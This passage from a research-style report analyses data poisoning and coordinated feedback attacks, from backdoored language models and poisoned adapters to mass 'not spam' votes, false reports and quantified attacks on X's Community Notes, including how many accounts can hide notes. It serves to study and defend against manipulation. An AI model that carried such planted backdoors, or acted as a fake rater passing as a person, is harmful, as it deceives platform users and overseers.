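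The second method checked the adapter's weights for unusual patterns, without running the model. It worked perfectly for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but for the larger model it ranked a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one only 65% of the time. Users would therefore have to calibrate this method separately for each model, using adapters they already know to be clean or poisoned.

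### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach is to limit the harm any one example can do, without trying to identify the bad ones. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content. The models vote on every new item. An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

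Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 that a message is harmful, a lead of 240. If the adversary changes one model's answer, "harmful" loses a vote and "harmless" gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After 119 inserted examples, the worst possible result is 501 to 499, and the answer is still "harmful". One more could produce a tie, and the answer would then depend on the rule for breaking ties. In general, the number of insertions that can never change the answer is:

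(winning votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

If ties go to the runner-up, the lead has to be reduced by one before it is divided. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the same vote withstands 59 alterations.

Unlike the SpamBayes defence that rejected harmful training messages, this guarantee holds however cleverly the adversary designs the examples. It does not mean the answer is correct, and it is weak when the vote is close. A vote of 510 to 490 is safe against only nine insertions, or ten if ties go to the original winner.

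The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows results for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs. The fifth column gives the number of insertions or removals that at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly. Training times are totals for a single graphics processor, although the models can train in parallel.

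| Images (training examples) | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs (50,000) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs (50,000) | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs (50,000) | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None | 5 hours |
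| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

The method works well for digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. Photographs are harder, and splitting the data further reduced accuracy and weakened the guarantee. The method also runs every new item through every model, which would take a lot of computation for a detector that handles many items.

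The results are much better if the adversary can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, the vote on photographs was 89% accurate, and for at least half of the test images, an adversary could change 392 labels without changing the result of the vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, a dataset of *N* examples can withstand at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, splitting the data among several models and having them vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible.

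Pretrained models need few examples for fine-tuning, so a developer could fairly easily divide a fine-tuning dataset into many parts. But if all the models came from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in it could change every vote. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean splitting the pretraining data too. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 separately pretrained models, even if all of them would agree without the poisoning. Dividing the 260 billion tokens from the 13-billion-parameter experiment among them would leave each with only about 520 million.

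### The Pravda network

Governments could also try to influence models through the open web. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that this differs from ordinary propaganda because the people it affects may never see the original material, only its later effects on the output of an AI system they trust. Hershkovitz recommends that governments treat public datasets and shared models as possible targets, require records of data sources early in development, and plan for some poisoning to succeed.

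One of the memorandum's main cases is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. Hershkovitz writes that the network has placed content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, and that this content may later enter training data or appear in an AI system's web searches.

Whether it has changed any model is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. Later that year, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found that chatbots rarely did so, and attributed the cases they found mainly to a lack of reliable sources on the topics. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a site's claims without having trained on them, so its answers alone do not prove that anyone poisoned its training data.

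The 250-document result does not settle the dispute, because training data contains a great deal of other text about a war or an election that can counteract propaganda, but none that would counteract a rare trigger phrase. In an experiment closer to the propaganda case, Graf and colleagues added text favouring one well-known company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. This biased the models towards the favoured company, but later training on ordinary instructions removed much of the effect. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest.

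## Mass reports: Gmail's "not spam" campaigns and organised feedback

Email users label messages every day by clicking "report spam" or "not spam", so providers do not have to search the web for labelled examples. Spammers can open accounts and click the same buttons.

*The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes two uses for the clicks. Gmail combined them with its filter's own classifications to give each sending domain or internet address a reputation, and treated all mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. It also used the clicks as labels to train the filter. Many people rarely clicked either button, and many hardly ever looked in their spam folder, so honest "not spam" clicks were scarce and easy to outnumber. If honest recipients mark a sender's messages "not spam" 50 times in a week and a spammer's accounts do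 so 1,000 times, the spammer's clicks make up 95% of the total.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found that spammers at a large webmail provider used bots to control stolen accounts and vote "not spam" on the spam that arrived in them, so that the computers sending it could continue for longer. The researchers searched four months of voting data for clusters of such accounts and identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with 100 million honest users would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them.

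Seven years later, Google researcher Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups used the same tactic against Gmail, regularly reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift what the filter learned. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part or whether any attempt got more spam into inboxes.

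### False complaints and ratings

People can also use feedback to get something legitimate penalised. In 2017, according to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down the news channel CNN's app in Google's and Apple's stores. Others abuse feedback to hurt a competitor or take revenge.

On social networks, adversaries usually file complaints. Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly removed, typically to silence someone. In December 2021, the company announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government (Meta, 2021). Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* quotes Meta as saying that the network filed hundreds of complaints, and in some cases thousands, mainly from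 authentic and duplicate accounts.

More recent figures mostly lack detail. Google reported that in 2025 it blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in its Play store, some meant to raise an app's rating and others to lower it. It also said it had prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted by "review bombing", but did not explain how it estimated this or how many apps the figure covered. With a simple average, pulling an app with 10,000 ratings from 4.5 stars down to 4.0 takes about 1,670 one-star ratings. An app with 100 ratings would need only 17, so small developers are much easier to hurt.

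YouTube publishes figures on false copyright complaints, though a single person can file one without coordination. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the example of a creator trying to remove a video that competes for the same audience. YouTube judged more than 6% of the requests made through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate of attempted abuse in its other copyright tools. It limits access to Content ID, its automated system, to a few thousand vetted users. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* quotes YouTube's explanation that one bad reference file can affect hundreds or thousands of videos.

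These figures count attempts that the platforms noticed. They do not show how often false complaints succeed, which outsiders can rarely find out. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, notes that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not provide the content the centre needed to review the decision. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) does not include mass reporting among the five kinds of threat it covers. The public evidence therefore establishes that organised false feedback exists and that platforms spend effort on it, but gives little indication of how much damage it does.

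### Limiting what each account can contribute

Bursztein's first recommendation is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A provider can do this by limiting how many reports it counts from each account.

Suppose honest users file 1,000,000 reports, at most five each, and an adversary files 500 from each of 2,000 fake accounts. Without a limit per account, half of all reports are fake. The table shows the effect of counting at most five reports per account.

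| Limit per account | Fake accounts | Fake reports counted | Share of all counted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 575,000 | 2,875,000 | 74% |

The limit makes the adversary's task a hundred times larger, since regaining half of the total now takes 200,000 accounts. Whether that is enough depends on how cheap accounts are. The last row uses a real figure from Meta's August report, which describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts that someone mass-produced in Pakistan and left mostly dormant. Meta thinks they were intended for scammers and does not link them to false reporting, but they show that one operation can create accounts on this scale. Bursztein also acknowledges that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create the black markets that sell them.

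A limit also changes what the provider has to look for, because an account that files 500 reports stands out but one that files five looks like any other user. Meta notes that dormant accounts show none of the behaviour its usual classifiers rely on. It found the Pakistani network partly through registration information and names that no Hindi speaker would use.

Limiting the number of reports counted per account also discards honest reports. If 1,000 diligent people had filed 300,000 of the million honest reports, a limit of five would leave only 5,000 of theirs. The adversary would then need 141,000 accounts to supply half of the total, instead of 200,000. Bursztein's alternative is to give each further report from the same account less weight. If the second report counts for a half, the third for a third and so on, 500 reports from one account count for less than seven, but none are discarded.

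Neither method stops an adversary who concentrates on one target. The fake accounts' 1% share is an average over all reports. If honest users have filed only 200 reports about one sender, and all 10,000 counted fake reports are about that sender, 98% of the counted reports about it are fake. Counting only one report per account for each sender still leaves 2,000 fake reports against 200 honest ones.

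### Comparing models and testing them on trusted data

The next two safeguards check the retrained model before it goes into use. The provider can run the old and new models on the same traffic, act only on the old model's verdicts, and see how often the two disagree. It can also try the new model on a small share of users first, or run it on past traffic.

This kind of comparison would catch a campaign that shifts the whole filter, but it can miss one that helps a single spammer. Suppose both models classify 10 million messages, and ordinary retraining changes the verdict on 50,000 of them, or 0.5%. If poisoning lets through another 2,000 messages from one spammer, the figure rises to 0.52%, which no one would notice. Grouping the changed verdicts by sender would give the provider a better chance, because 2,000 changes in the same direction for one sender would stand out.

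The comparison also cannot show which model is right. A new kind of spam should change the filter's verdicts, so blocking every large change would leave users unprotected against it. Because the comparison is only between each model and the previous one, an adversary can spread the shift over many rounds of retraining, as in the boiling frog attack on network traffic.

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated collection of labelled attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before launch. Like the test set the Berkeley group proposed in 2006, it reveals only shifts that affect the kinds of items it already contains.

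In a representative test set with 5,000 spam messages, a campaign that sends 0.02% of all spam would account for one message on average. If the provider requires 99% accuracy on the spam, it allows 50 errors, so a new model could miss that message and still pass. The provider also has to keep adding new examples, and if it takes their labels from user reports, the adversary can influence the test as well as the training. The set is also unlikely to include mail from the newsletter or small business that a false complaint campaign targets.

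### Keeping reports separate from penalties

Bursztein advises platforms to guard against false complaints by never letting feedback lead directly to a penalty. They should first assess whether the feedback is authentic, then combine it with other evidence. A thousand complaints from one organised group may contain no more information than one, as with antivirus engines that copied one another.

According to Meta's August report, victims often do not file complaints, which is another reason not to rely on complaints alone. People who saw the bait posts of a large gift-card fraud network often took them for ordinary unwanted content, and donors to fake charities may never learn that they were deceived. A harmful account can therefore have far fewer complaints than a harmless one, which may have thousands.

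Checking authenticity does not solve the problem when the accounts belong to real people, as many in the Vietnamese network apparently did. It can confirm that a person filed a complaint, but not that the complaint is true. Someone still has to examine the content, and an adversary can flood the reviewers by reporting many different items. For app ratings, a complete separation is impossible because the average rating is the result users see, so the store can only decide which ratings to count.

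Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it. Google has seen "countless cases" in which attackers promoted legitimate content with fake engagement, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent people penalised. Google (2018) wrote that when it finds manipulated ratings in the Play store, it acts on the app as well as the ratings. A developer could therefore harm a rival by buying five-star ratings for the rival's app, unless Google first establishes who ordered them.

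### How large a group has to be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group must be to steer a classifier that learns from everyone's data. Their theory uses the following quantities:

- The group's size, α, is the share of the training data that its members supply.
- The signal is a change that members make to their items, such as adding an unusual character to a text. Its rarity, ξ, is the share of ordinary items that already contain it.
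- The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier gives a random ordinary item the label the group wants, once someone has added the signal to it.

If members can choose both the content and the label of their items, and the classifier always picks the most probable label given its training data, then:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Δ measures how strongly ordinary data contradict the group. It is the largest lead that any other label has over the group's label among ordinary items with the signal, and is at most 1.

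For each possible item that contains the signal, the classifier in effect chooses the most common label among the matching training examples. The group can fail only on items where ordinary examples outnumber its own. Ordinary items with the signal make up only ξ of the ordinary data, so this can happen on only a limited part of the group's items. Adding up these possible failures gives the amount subtracted from 1.

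Real classifiers are imperfect. Hardt and colleagues describe this by a number ε, which is 0 for the ideal classifier, and replace Δ in the formula by:

((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When Δ is at its maximum of 1 and ε is 0.1, this equals 1.25, which slightly weakens the guarantee. The next table gives the group size that guarantees 90% success, assuming the ideal classifier and the maximum Δ.

| Ordinary items that already contain the signal | Group size that is enough |
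|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |

The second row matches the example of the contribution limit, which cut fake accounts' share of all reports to 1%. That is still enough for 90% success if the fake reports all have a signal found in 0.1% of honest ones, because 10,000 fake reports then have the signal, compared with 1,000 honest ones. A limit that protects the filter's general accuracy can therefore leave it open to a campaign built around something rare, such as a new sending domain.

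A real classifier needs a certain number of examples before it learns a signal, as in the experiment where 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not. The formula assumes a classifier that learns perfectly from its data, so it wrongly implies that a signal absent from ordinary data would work for a group of any size.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained a language model on 25,000 of them to recognise up to ten skills in software and IT, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. The group's signal was a small dash, which did not otherwise occur in the résumés, inserted after every 20 words. They measured success by adding the dash to all the test résumés and checking whether the model assigned the skill the group wanted.

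When members could change both the text and the label, the group consistently succeeded with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. A false "not spam" click corresponds to this easier case, because a spammer who controls the sender and the receiving account writes the message and chooses its label.

Members who could change only the text had to work with résumés that already had the desired label. They needed about 10% of those résumés, which was 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, they could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but often failed to make it the top prediction.

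Training the model for longer made small groups more successful, so the better a classifier fits its data, the more easily a group can steer it. Replacing some of the labels with random ones also helped the group, because the ordinary data then contradicted the group's examples less. User reports contain many careless clicks, and this noise probably lowers the number of accounts a spammer needs. How often members inserted the dash made almost no difference.

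The experiment used one dataset and one type of model, and nobody tried to detect the manipulation. An operator who searched the training data for rare symbols would have found the dash immediately. The theory describes what a group can do when its data reach the classifier, so any filtering beforehand makes the group's task harder.

### More than one group

Several groups may try to influence the same classifier. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) set this up with résumés, giving each group its own character to insert and its own job category to promote. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to any number of groups.

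For each item that contains a group's signal, their bound counts the group's own examples in its favour. Examples from outsiders and other groups count against it if they link the item to a different label, and can help if they link it to the same one. The bound also subtracts an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the data grows. A group can calculate a cautious version of the bound from its own data without knowing what the others plan. Battiloro and colleagues checked that the bounds held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census data.

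Several small campaigns with the same target can therefore add up to a large one, even if each is too small to raise suspicion. Campaigns that submit opposite labels for the same items weaken each other.

The platform can also limit how much any single record changes the model during training. Differential privacy does this, usually by capping each record's effect and adding random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise (2025)* found that it can make collective action less successful. It works somewhat like a contribution limit and has a similar drawback, because it also reduces the effect of rare patterns that honest users report correctly.

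### Groups with legitimate aims

Hardt and colleagues wrote their theory for freelancers and delivery workers whose income depends on a platform's algorithms, not for spammers, and called their approach "decidedly not adversarial". Workers might add a harmless mark to their résumés so that the classifier recognises their skills.

A group might also want a classifier to ignore something, such as a sensitive personal characteristic, but this usually takes more people. When removing the characteristic changes the label probabilities by 1 percentage point on average, the theory guarantees 90% success against an ideal classifier only if the group supplies about 17% of the data.

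Workers face an obstacle that spammers do not. Joining takes effort, and people who stay out may share the benefits. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, joining is worthwhile only if:

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is the cost of taking part, measured on the same scale as success, and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders receive anyway. If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody gains by joining until the group's success exceeds 0.4. A spammer who controls 10,000 fake accounts can use them all without having to persuade anyone to join.

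A platform cannot identify abuse from evidence of coordination alone, because neighbours who organise to report a real scam produce the same sudden burst of complaints as a network trying to silence a journalist. Meta's definition of mass reporting depends on whether the removal would be wrong, so the platform has to look at what people reported.

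## Community Notes: coordinated raters against a scoring model

X's Community Notes deals with coordinated feedback by giving less weight to agreement among people who usually agree. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A model uses the ratings to determine which notes everyone sees. X says it shows a note if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful".

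The core model relies almost entirely on evidence from raters and does not process the text of the note or the post. An adversary with enough accounts can therefore supply the same kind of evidence as everyone else. The method has spread since X, then called Twitter, launched it in 2021. Meta has adopted X's algorithm, and TikTok and Google run similar programmes.

### How the model scores a note

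The model treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that a user *u* will give to a note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater term i_u is higher for people who rate generously. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the model learns from who agrees with whom. This scale typically corresponds to political orientation (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026). When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, so the model predicts a higher rating. The note term i_n is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

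X refits the model every hour, choosing values that bring its predictions close to the actual ratings while penalising large values. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), publication currently requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a note factor between -0.5 and 0.5. Notes must also pass further checks. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

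Suppose μ and every rater term are 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use. The model then predicts a rating of 0.34 from every rater before adding the note's terms. A "helpful" rating, scored as 1, is 0.66 above that prediction, and a "not helpful" rating, scored as 0, is 0.34 below it. One camp of raters has a factor of 0.5 and the other has -0.5. The table uses these fixed values and X's current penalties.

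| Ratings | Note term | Note factor | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "helpful" from each camp | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 "helpful" from one camp | 0.24 | 0.61 | No |
| 100 "helpful" from one camp | 0.28 | 0.71 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from one camp, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 0.11 | 0.74 | No |

When only one camp supports a note, the ratings could mean that the note is good or that it suits that camp. The penalty on factors is a fifth of the penalty on the other terms, so the model attributes much of the support to viewpoint. If the camp has a factor of *f* and grows without limit, the note term approaches:

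0.66 / (1 + 5f²)

The camp at 0.5 can raise the note term only to 0.29, so it can never publish a note on its own, however many members vote. A more moderate camp at 0.3 could raise the note term to 0.46, but the note's factor would then be 0.68, which is above the limit.

The penalty also delays notes that both camps like. Laprevotte calculates that it acts like about nine extra ratings that leave nothing for the note term to explain. With balanced support from *k* raters, the note term equals the average amount left to explain times *k*/(*k* + 9). Even if both camps are unanimous, the note in the example needs 14 ratings.

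Requiring support from both camps gives each a near-veto. Adding three "not helpful" ratings from one camp to the successful note in the table lowers its term from 0.46 to 0.39, which is enough to hide it despite its 20 supporters.

### Simulated raters who vote notes down

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness by running X's published code on artificial ratings. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the same uneven pattern of activity as X's real data. The researchers assigned each note a viewpoint and a true level of helpfulness, and each rater a viewpoint and a level of generosity. They could therefore check which notes deserved publication, which is impossible with real notes.

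Some raters were "bad" and voted against notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters did not have to coordinate. X's code includes a reputation filter that drops raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts. The filter removed most bad raters while they were rare, but at about 12% they had shifted the verdicts so far that their ratings looked accurate.

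In another test, the bad raters voted only against helpful notes from one side. It took about 20% of raters to suppress all of these notes, and notes from the other side were unaffected. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on the combination of these conditions, between 5% and 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

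These shares apply to the whole pool of raters. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 accounts. But an adversary targeting one note needs to outweigh only the people who rate it. The median note that X publishes has 57 ratings, so 5% would be about three.

Even without bad raters, the algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the baseline simulation. It missed only 1.3% in a smaller dataset where every rater rated every note, so most of the errors probably come from having too few ratings per note.

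### Accounts that pose as both camps

Truong and colleagues did not test promoting bad notes, which requires a different approach. In the worked example, the note with 20 supporters from one camp has a term of 0.24. Four more supporters from the same camp raise it only to 0.25. Four accounts that appear to belong to the other camp, with factors of -0.4, raise it to 0.41 and lower the note's factor to 0.28, so the note passes both limits. If ten real members of the other camp have already rated the note "not helpful", the same method requires 19 such accounts.

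An account's factor depends entirely on how it has rated other notes, so an adversary can choose that factor. Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as someone with a chosen viewpoint would. The factors the model assigned them ranged from -0.4 to 0.4. Mimicking opinions in this way prepares the accounts to supply what the researchers call "synthetic consensus".

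The team then calculated how many extra ratings would lift real notes past 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten, first for the positions the simulated accounts had reached and then for the full range of positions among real raters.

| Original note term | Positions reached in the simulation | Full range of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Below -0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
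| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 10.7%" assumes the full range, which its simulated accounts did not reach. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from attacks by fewer than ten accounts, and notes already close to the threshold were the most vulnerable.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. In the worked example, if someone from the supporting camp with an extreme factor of 1 rates the one-sided note "helpful", the note term rises from 0.24 to 0.25. If that person rates it "not helpful", the term rises to 0.28 instead. This happens because the model had attributed much of the camp's support to viewpoint, and the extreme member's dislike is evidence against that explanation.

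Laprevotte compared promotion with suppression by simulating attacks on 10,000 notes of each kind, using established accounts:

| Coordinated accounts, at most | Waiting notes published | Published notes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Hiding a note is therefore much easier than getting one published, at least until the group is large. One account can have a large effect because many published notes barely qualify. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the model, their median note term was only 0.416. The percentages are rough because the reconstruction leaves out several of X's filters and passes only about 60% of the notes that the real core model published. These differences alone don't explain such a large gap between promotion and suppression.

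### Manipulation observed on X

All these attacks were simulated. The best documented case on the platform is much simpler. According to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others tied to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts as unhelpful and wrote their own notes, sometimes identically worded, arguing that no correction was needed.

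An unusually high proportion of the notes later disappeared. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It could not establish who ran the accounts, and it says some of their objections were correct and some of their attempts failed. Other Conservative supporters may also have voted against the notes, so it is unclear how much of the effect the five accounts caused. But the simulations suggest that a group this size could have had a large effect without posing as Labour supporters.

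People also organise to get notes published. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that users coordinated on the messaging service Telegram to push fact-checks. There is no comparable public case of accounts building up false viewpoints on both sides. Such accounts would be harder to find because they would look like people who disagree.

### Safeguards

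X requires contributors to have been active on the platform for six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), they may write notes only after earning five points, which they gain when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose when their ratings don't.

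These scores also affect whose ratings count. According to X's documentation page *Contributor scores*, a rating counts towards the score only if it was made before the note received its first verdict. A rater therefore cannot build a reputation by copying verdicts. An account that imitates a sensible rater can still build one, because it already has to rate many notes plausibly to establish its viewpoint.

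Limiting how much each account contributes, as is done against mass reports, does little to protect a single note because each account already has only one vote on it. X does check the influence of its most active raters by recalculating each note's score without the top 0.1% of them. A note that then scores too low must gather more ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) supports the concern about these raters, as it found that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionately large share of the ratings.

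X also checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and can discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them. Reusing a group of accounts is therefore risky, but a group that acts only once leaves little evidence of coordination. A published note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but accounts posing as both sides would meet that requirement automatically.

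Selvam and colleagues therefore designed a check based on random sampling, which X has adopted. X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes. Although an adversary can choose which notes to rate, it cannot choose which accounts X asks. X calculates a separate score from the ratings it requested and does not publish the note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one.

The researchers estimate that promoting one note with ten accounts would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone service. If X sampled 1% of contributors, the adversary would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. Both figures include only one month of phone service per account. They don't account for the other safeguards or for real raters who might vote against a bad note once it became visible.

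The sampling check, the minimum for each side and the check on the busiest raters can all keep a bad note from appearing, but none of them restores a good note that coordinated raters have hidden. Most of X's safeguards therefore address the promotion of bad notes, although suppressing good ones takes fewer accounts and is the kind of manipulation that Indicator documented.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. But X would need a reliable way to tell which side a note belongs to, and the model's own estimates become less accurate under attack.

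*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose judgments better reflect a note's quality, and argues that this weakens naive attacks. This weighting might be less effective against an adversary whose accounts have spent months rating other notes sensibly.

### Notes that never appear

This caution means that X publishes few notes, and publishes them late. Of 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11%. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025, by which time most posts have reached most of their readers. X also holds each successful note for 30 to 60 minutes to see whether more ratings change the result.

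Many unpublished notes are probably good enough to publish. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 that met all the core model's main conditions except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would eventually have passed if later ratings had resembled the earlier ones. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X has already published. The measures include the support, opposition and number of ratings from each side. Adding this rule to X's current system would have published 39% more notes. Among randomly sampled raters, 86% of ratings for the added notes were "helpful", compared with 91% for X's own selection.

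The proposal would also reduce the share of published notes that one established account could hide from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raise the share of waiting notes that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. A stricter version would lower the promotion figure to 11.9% but would lose nearly half the additional notes.

Some accurate notes fail because the two camps disagree about the facts. In June 2026, posts claimed that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. One post had 4.6 million views. The researcher Renée DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none won enough agreement to appear. That result did not require coordination, and the model cannot easily distinguish a camp that sincerely rejects a correction from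 one that is trying to hide it.

The problem continued during the midterm campaign, when NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure does not show how many notes failed because of disagreement, manipulation or a lack of ratings.

### AI writers and human raters

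AI systems now write many of the notes that volunteers rate. X opened an official interface for them in September 2025. A year later, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reported that X's own AI system, the Community Writer, had produced 52% of the notes X published. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Human raters still decide which AI-written notes appear.

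AI has therefore increased the supply of notes but not of ratings. Miller and colleagues designed the Community Writer to delete some of its weaker proposals. If the supply of notes still grows faster than the number of raters, each note will receive fewer ratings, which generally makes notes easier to manipulate. AI writers may also create a new opening for coordinated input. Users' requests for notes help determine which posts the writers see, so a group could direct them towards its opponents' posts, although it would still have to get the resulting notes past the raters.

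AI-run raters would be a more direct threat, but none of these studies reports finding them on X. According to Selvam and colleagues, no Community Notes programme offers a public interface for submitting ratings, so an AI rater would have to pass as a person using the site. AI raters would save the adversary little money, since casting the votes accounts for only about 50 cents of the estimated $30. The larger saving would be the labour of keeping many accounts active for months, each with consistent and believable opinions.
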